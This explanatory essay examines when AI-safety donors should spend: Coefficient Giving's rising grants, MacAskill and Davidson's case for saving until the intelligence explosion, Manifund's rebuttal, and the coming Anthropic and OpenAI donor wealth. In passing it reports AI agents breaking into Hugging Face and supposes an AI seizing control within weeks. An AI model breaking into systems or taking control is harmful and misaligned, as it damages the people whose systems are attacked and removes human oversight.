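A commenter on Open Philanthropy's forum post about the plan called it "far too conservative". He estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year and could draw on more than $20 billion in total, a figure he took from Bloomberg's profile of Moskovitz. Even after doubling, AI spending would be under 2% of the total a year. The people who had thought most about AGI often gave median dates less than ten years away, and many gave dates less than five. The comparison is a little unfair, because the $20 billion also had to pay for global health and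 farm animal welfare. If longtermist work received 30–50% of the money, as Karnofsky had assumed in 2023, $150 million would be 1.5–2.5% of its share, which is still low for someone with ten-year timelines.

The reply was that the main obstacle was "lack of staff capacity". Open Philanthropy was trying hard to hire but couldn't find enough qualified people for its AI roles. Berger's figures support this, since yearly grantmaking on catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of staff working on it had only doubled. Another option raised in the discussion was to give away more dollars per hour of staff time.

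Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical AI safety research, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back funding in his area. But he said that when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. If so, extra staff would have had to help create projects as well as assess them.

A funder can bring spending forward only if it has people to find the grants. While the main funder is short of staff, an outside donor who knows of a good project may do more good by funding it now than by waiting for the main funder to catch up. With enough staff, if a dollar for AI safety does more good in 2025 than in 2029, a funder with short timelines should in theory move money from 2029 to 2025 until the last dollar spent in each year does equal good. Other donors could then give in either year with the same result.

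A funder can't always find a qualified grantmaker quickly by spending more on hiring, which is how a defender of the theory could propose to remove the imbalance. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider to lead its technical safety grants, failed to find one, and gave the job to Favaloro in late 2024.

Berger soon conceded that Open Philanthropy had not balanced its spending well across years. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that the rate of spending on technical safety research in 2024, when roughly $50 million was committed, "was too slow". He blamed both the difficulty of hiring and disappointment with earlier technical grants, which had made Open Philanthropy slow to notice that better AI systems were making such research more productive. Open Philanthropy later said it was glad that the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported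 some of this work in the meantime.

The same review left open whether to advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster" as timelines shortened. Berger said the answer depended heavily on whether his staff could find enough cost-effective grants to absorb the money quickly.

### From $168 million to over $1 billion

A year later, Berger was more worried about short timelines. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), he wrote that people with short AGI timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, and it hadn't. A new team led by Claire Zabel, a longtime staff member, was working out what to fund if transformative AI arrived within a few years. Good Ventures was eager to give faster.

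Even so, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. His staff could either give more to existing organisations or help start new ones, and both would take up their limited time. A new organisation takes far more work per dollar at first, but it might be able to use large sums in 2027 and 2028. If he had to choose, he preferred that later growth. That choice depends on there being enough time for the growth to happen, which is less likely if AI timelines are short.

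The warning proved too cautious. About six months later, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reported a steep rise in spending. Her totals cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training researchers, while Berger's letter gives figures for technical safety alone.

| Year | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Technical safety alone |
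|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | – |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Oehlsen gave shorter timelines as her first reason for the increase. Many experts now expected advanced AI sooner, and so did she, because of AI companies' revenue growth, her own daily use of the technology, and rapid progress in AI, especially in coding agents. She thought most of the work was worth funding even if AI took longer. Her second reason was the prospect of new donors, whose money the field needs to be ready to use.

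Coefficient Giving did much of this by granting more money per hour of staff time. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving agreed to give $10 million to help him start an institute. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026.

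If the critic's estimate of $20 billion in capital is still about right, AI commitments rose from 0.8% of capital in 2024 to about 5% in 2026, which was once the cap for all causes combined. If AI's share of the capital is 30–50%, the $1 billion committed in 2026 is 10–17% of that share, well within the 5–35% that Cook and Corlouer recommended. Both rates could be too high, because the $20 billion estimate dates from 2024, Moskovitz's fortune may have grown since, and some commitments cover several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for the AI safety lab Redwood Research. Still, the increase is large enough that the old complaint about spending under 2% a year no longer applies.

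Oehlsen says staff time remains the main limit. Shorter timelines have worsened the shortage in one way, as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving explains in the 2026 post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The team now spends more of its time looking for people to fill gaps that no good applicant has offered to fill. This takes far more work per dollar than assessing applications, so the team closed an open request for proposals to make time for it, though it would have preferred to keep the request running.

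## Is the arrival of AGI a deadline for giving?

The case for spending quickly assumes that money loses most of its value once AGI arrives. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought disputed this in a July 2026 podcast episode from the organization, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They argued that large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. They think short timelines are a reason to save, though they present this as early-stage research.

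### Why short timelines might favour saving

MacAskill and Davidson think a donor who expects transformative AI can plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing in AI, because the stock market doesn't seem to have priced it in. If money grew tenfold in three years, the toy comparison would favour saving unless the yearly chance of AGI exceeded 54%, even if money became worthless afterwards. But the comparison treats growth and AGI as independent, and AI shares would probably rise that much only if AGI arrived or came very close. The gains are therefore largest in the worlds where a deadline would matter most, and the argument for investing works only if money stays useful after the intelligence explosion begins.

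Donations might still be useful after AGI arrives, partly because AI could do the work that charities, and funders such as Coefficient Giving, now struggle to hire people for. If AI workers could fully replace human ones, an organisation could grow about as fast as it could buy computing power, and a donor could even have an AI run a foundation. MacAskill and Davidson would direct AI researchers towards defences against biological weapons, information security, and interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. They would also fund neglected subjects that need little more than thought, such as population ethics.

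They also expect that when intellectual work becomes cheap, the prices of other things will shift relative to it, and a donor who adapts faster than large institutions may be able to buy some very valuable things for little. Some problems will also be easier to fix once they exist. For example, MacAskill and Davidson worry that only a small elite will have superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. A donor can't pay to spread that advice more widely until someone has built the systems that give it.

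They had several doubts about waiting. New money might crowd out what a saver hoped to fund, a richer world might offer worse opportunities, and very fast spending later might attract grifters. Donors' values might also drift while they wait, though a donor could guard against this by irrevocably giving control of the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. MacAskill and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, presumably because a small donor can put everything into the best few grants available today.

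### Five per cent or fifty?

Carol N (2026) replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written on behalf of Manifund, a platform that helps donors find and fund projects. Forethought had shown Manifund a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thought 30–50% was closer to right.

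A donor with $10 billion would spend $500 million under MacAskill's figure and $3–5 billion under Manifund's. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1.5% of the starting sum a year for MacAskill and 9–15% for Manifund. Cook and Corlouer's recommended range of 5–35% includes Manifund's rate but not MacAskill's. MacAskill's rate is also below the legal minimum payout for American private foundations, so a donor following it would have to keep most of the money outside such a foundation.

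Carol N accepts that AI investments may do extremely well, but future donors who believe in AI already own AI shares, so their money will grow just as fast. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all funding, while people with wealth tied up in AI companies are waiting to give $100 billion a year. If the donor waits until AI shares have risen tenfold, the $1 billion becomes $10 billion, but the new donors' $100 billion a year becomes $1 trillion, and the donor's share of funding falls from 50% to 1%.

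If a donor's impact is proportional to that share, giving now does fifty times as much good. Berger makes nearly the same assumption when he treats returns as logarithmic. But assuming proportional impact implies that the problems stay the same size however much money arrives. MacAskill and Davidson instead think a given share of funding will achieve far more during the intelligence explosion. They could accept all of Carol N's arithmetic and still favour waiting if they thought the opportunities would be more than fifty times better.

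The example also seems to compare funding for one field with funding for all causes. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so $1 billion can be half of all funding only in a narrow field such as AI safety. But the $100 billion a year appears to be everything that AI donors might give to any cause. A donor who cares about AI safety should count only the part that goes to AI safety.

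### Will the new donors give?

*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) gives the best-known estimate of the coming money. Nan Ransohoff, who runs public-goods work at the payments company Stripe, counted the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's seven co-founders and Anthropic's employees. The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion in May, and the co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. The Next Web gives her total as roughly $370 billion. If the donors pay out 10% of that each year, they will give $37 billion a year, which most people round up to $40 billion. That is well under half of Manifund's $100 billion.

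In Asterisk's July discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger called the estimate reasonable as an order of magnitude. He compared $40 billion a year to five Gates Foundations, or to the American foreign aid cut in 2025. He warned that the estimate depends on the value of two volatile companies and on donors giving at an unprecedented pace.

The political theorist Rob Reich, who debated him, pointed out that wealthy people have historically given away only 1–1.5% a year, even during earlier waves of new fortunes. He expected many of the new donors to use donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but never require the money to reach a charity. The firms that run these funds earn fees on whatever stays invested. Berger was less worried, because he understood them to pay out about 20% of their assets a year on average. An August 2026 commentary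 in Fortune puts the figure at around a quarter. Either rate is faster than Ransohoff assumed. But as Reich said, nobody publishes figures for individual accounts, so a few donors who give a lot could be raising the average while many others give little or nothing.

The table below is a rough test of how much this matters. It starts from Manifund's $2 billion field, adds new giving of N billion dollars a year at today's share prices, and assumes everyone's money grows tenfold. The growth cancels out, so the patient donor's share is 1 / (2 + N). The last column shows how many times more good a given share of funding would have to do later for waiting to break even. The assumption that a tenth of the new money goes to the donor's own field is only illustrative.

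| New giving each year | Patient donor's later share | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (Manifund) | 1% | 51 times |
| $37 billion (Ransohoff) | 2.6% | 20 times |
| $5.6 billion (Ransohoff's assets, paying out 1.5%) | 13% | 3.8 times |
| $3.7 billion (a tenth of Ransohoff's yearly figure) | 18% | 2.9 times |
| $0.56 billion (a tenth, paying out 1.5%) | 39% | 1.3 times |

Any amount of new money favours giving now, so Carol N is right about the direction. The size of the advantage is much less certain. A fifty-fold improvement in opportunities is hard to believe, but a threefold one is easy to imagine if AI can do most of a charity's work.

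Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 increased the amount promised but has not yet released much of the money. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and the founders' pledge at $112 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a new public benefit fund. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake is still worth $220 billion, these three sources total about $407 billion before counting employees' donations, so Ransohoff's total now looks a little low.

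Charities will have to wait for most of this money because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic will match employees' gifts at up to three to one, but Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, stresses that the founders' pledge isn't binding and that all of this giving depends on the share price. A 10% fall in the price would reduce the founders' pledge alone by about $11 billion. The founders could make their pledge binding by giving up control of the shares now, as MacAskill and Davidson suggest.

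The new donors also won't necessarily fund what a patient donor would have funded. Berger expects them to defer to organisations like Coefficient Giving well under half the time. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he had "basically no idea" how much of the Anthropic money would come his way. A donor with unusual priorities is less likely to be crowded out, and so has less reason to hurry.

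### What more money can't speed up

Carol N's other main argument is that grants made now create better opportunities one to five years later. A new organisation has to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, and earn the trust of its staff and of outsiders. Funders also need practice, and giving more now lets them study more results before the largest sums arrive. Carol N thinks that few donors have gone quickly from small amounts to huge ones and done it well, and gives the novelist and philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who has tried.

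These things take calendar time, and it isn't obvious that AI workers would shorten it much. An organisation that can double in size each year still needs five years to grow from $5 million to $160 million. AI might design a safety test in an afternoon, but a government would still need time to decide whether to trust the people running it. Some physical work is also slow. One commenter on the reply gave the examples of growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories, and wanted this work done well before AGI because they expected the risks of war and pandemics to rise as AGI approaches.

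Redwood Research is a good example of early funding proving useful later. Coefficient Giving helped the AI safety lab get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. When a swarm of AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside investigators. Berger told Smith that this capacity clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. A donor who had saved the money until July could have offered to pay for an investigation but would have had trouble finding anyone to carry it out. This is a single case, chosen by Redwood's funder, but it is the kind that Carol N's argument predicts.

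Coefficient Giving's rapid expansion this year suggests that funders can scale up quickly, but it won't be clear for some time whether the new organisations can use the money well.

MacAskill concedes much of this. Carol N quotes him dividing a donor's options into three: giving to whatever they would have funded anyway, investing to give more later, and spending now on things that will let them give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks the third "will often actually look the best". He also worries that his whole argument might fail if learning to give well depends on a sequence of real-world trials that no amount of AI labour can speed up.

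Carol N replies that the first and third options are similar, since nearly any grant to a young organisation also prepares it to absorb more money. If so, the two sides mostly disagree about how much of this preparatory work there is to fund. MacAskill thinks large donors should fund the good opportunities that exist today, which he estimates at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N says it is easy to find more, and suggests politics, $100 million for Manifund's own regranting programme, and buying Hampshire College.

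The last two suggestions show only that someone could spend the money, and Manifund would benefit from one of them. Politics is a better example because elections have fixed dates. Carol N expects candidates and their supporters to spend $20 billion on the 2026 American elections and probably much more in 2028. If the intelligence explosion begins in 2029, the winners of the 2028 elections will be in charge of the government's response, and money saved until 2029 will be too late to affect who wins.

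### How long will donors have any influence?

MacAskill and Davidson's argument only requires money to keep its value during the intelligence explosion, so some familiar objections are weaker than they look. In a discussion that ScienceMon (2025) started with *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Cook added to his doubts about money after AGI by saying that even the good outcomes would probably look very strange. For instance, a superintelligent AI might run the world according to what humanity would want after careful reflection, and it isn't clear why it would give the rich a larger say. But this objection is about the world after the explosion, and MacAskill and Davidson would have spent most of the money by then.

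Caleb Maresca took nearly the opposite view from Cook. He argued that if AI replaces almost all human labour, people won't be able to earn their way out of poverty, and what they own before AGI may largely determine what they own afterwards. Billions of people could need help just as returns on capital are rising, and animals might need it too. Jackson Wagner thought this future was too specific to bet on. He expected a transition period when donors would be richer and know better what mattered, but everyone else would also have noticed that AGI was important. He concluded that it probably makes most sense to spend earlier, while the future is easier to change.

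Whether the arrival of AGI is a deadline for giving depends largely on how long the transition lasts. According to Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, AI that speeds up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, which would be long enough to make many grants. If an AI seized control within weeks, donors would have no time to act and might not even manage to sell their shares, a problem that Cook and Corlouer tried to capture with their fire alarm. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so estimates of its length rest on theory and on how quickly AI has sped up research so far.

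Carol N objects more to who would do the spending. Waiting until AI is better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounded to Carol N like "just letting AI take over". Carol N would rather use today's AI as widely as possible while people still have some control. MacAskill himself had earlier made a related point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argued that people can't always leave the challenges of such a period to future AI systems, because it will bring hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, and that preparation should start at once. This fits with spending now on whatever makes later giving work, but it is harder to reconcile with giving only 5% by the end of 2029.

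### Preventing a catastrophe or improving what follows

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rejected MacAskill's position outright. He argued that money saved for later will do vastly less good however things turn out. If they go badly, everyone will be dead or humanity will already have lost, and if they go well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to affect the outcome will have passed.

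This is a strong objection if the main aim is to prevent an AI catastrophe, since safety research has to come before the systems it is meant to make safe. It is weaker for someone with MacAskill's priorities. He thinks that even if humanity survives, some possible futures are far better than others, so improving the future may matter more than ensuring that humanity survives.

For example, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a typical surviving future is 20% as good as the best one possible. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16% of the maximum. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.2 percentage points to the expected value, while making the surviving future one percentage point better adds 0.8, four times as much. If the chance of survival were 20% and the surviving future 80% as good as possible, raising the chance of survival would add four times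 as much instead.

This disagreement therefore depends partly on forecasts of extinction risk and partly on judgements about what makes a future good, which no forecast can settle. People who share MacAskill's priorities can still disagree about when to give. Wagner also sees an enormous gap between the best futures and the typical one, but he leans towards spending early. To favour waiting, a donor also has to believe that the decisions that shape a good future will still be open during the intelligence explosion, and that money will affect them.

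### Are AI shares a good place to wait?

If AI shares already cost what they are worth, a donor has no special reason to expect them to grow tenfold. One commenter on Manifund said that anyone who could reliably find such returns should start a competitor to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. Another answered that a donor needs no special skill, since shares in obvious companies such as Nvidia had far outperformed the market over the previous couple of years. The first commenter replied that if everyone could see that Nvidia would keep rising, more people would buy it now. Nvidia's past gains are weak evidence about its future returns, because the current price already reflects them.

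At ten times its offer price, Anthropic would be worth $15 trillion, about half of what the American economy produces in a year. At a hundred times, it would be worth $150 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year. A hundredfold return on a company that large is possible only if AI makes the world economy much bigger. MacAskill and Davidson expect something like that and most investors probably don't, so the two groups disagree about prices largely because they disagree about the intelligence explosion.

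A donor who saves in AI shares will be richest when other AI donors are also rich. If those shares crash, AI safety funding will fall just when each dollar would do the most good. Patient donors who worry about crowding out may therefore do better with investments that hold their value in a crash, but they would give up the returns that made waiting attractive.

Mowshowitz also objected that investing in AI speeds up the technology a safety donor is worried about. The effect depends on whether the donor buys new shares or existing ones. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private sale held alongside it. The company received nothing more when investors later traded those shares with each other. A $1 billion purchase in the original sale would have supplied less than 1% of the total, and another investor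 might well have bought the same shares. Even Google's purchase of about $10 billion partly replaced other funding, because it reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from Google by $10 billion.

An employee who keeps existing shares therefore gives Anthropic no new capital, though there may be a small indirect effect, since a higher share price makes it cheaper for a company to raise money and pay staff. The effect on the donor may be a larger concern. Strict rules on AI could reduce the value of these shares, so people who hold them for years have a financial reason to oppose such rules, and charities that hope for their money have a reason to keep quiet.
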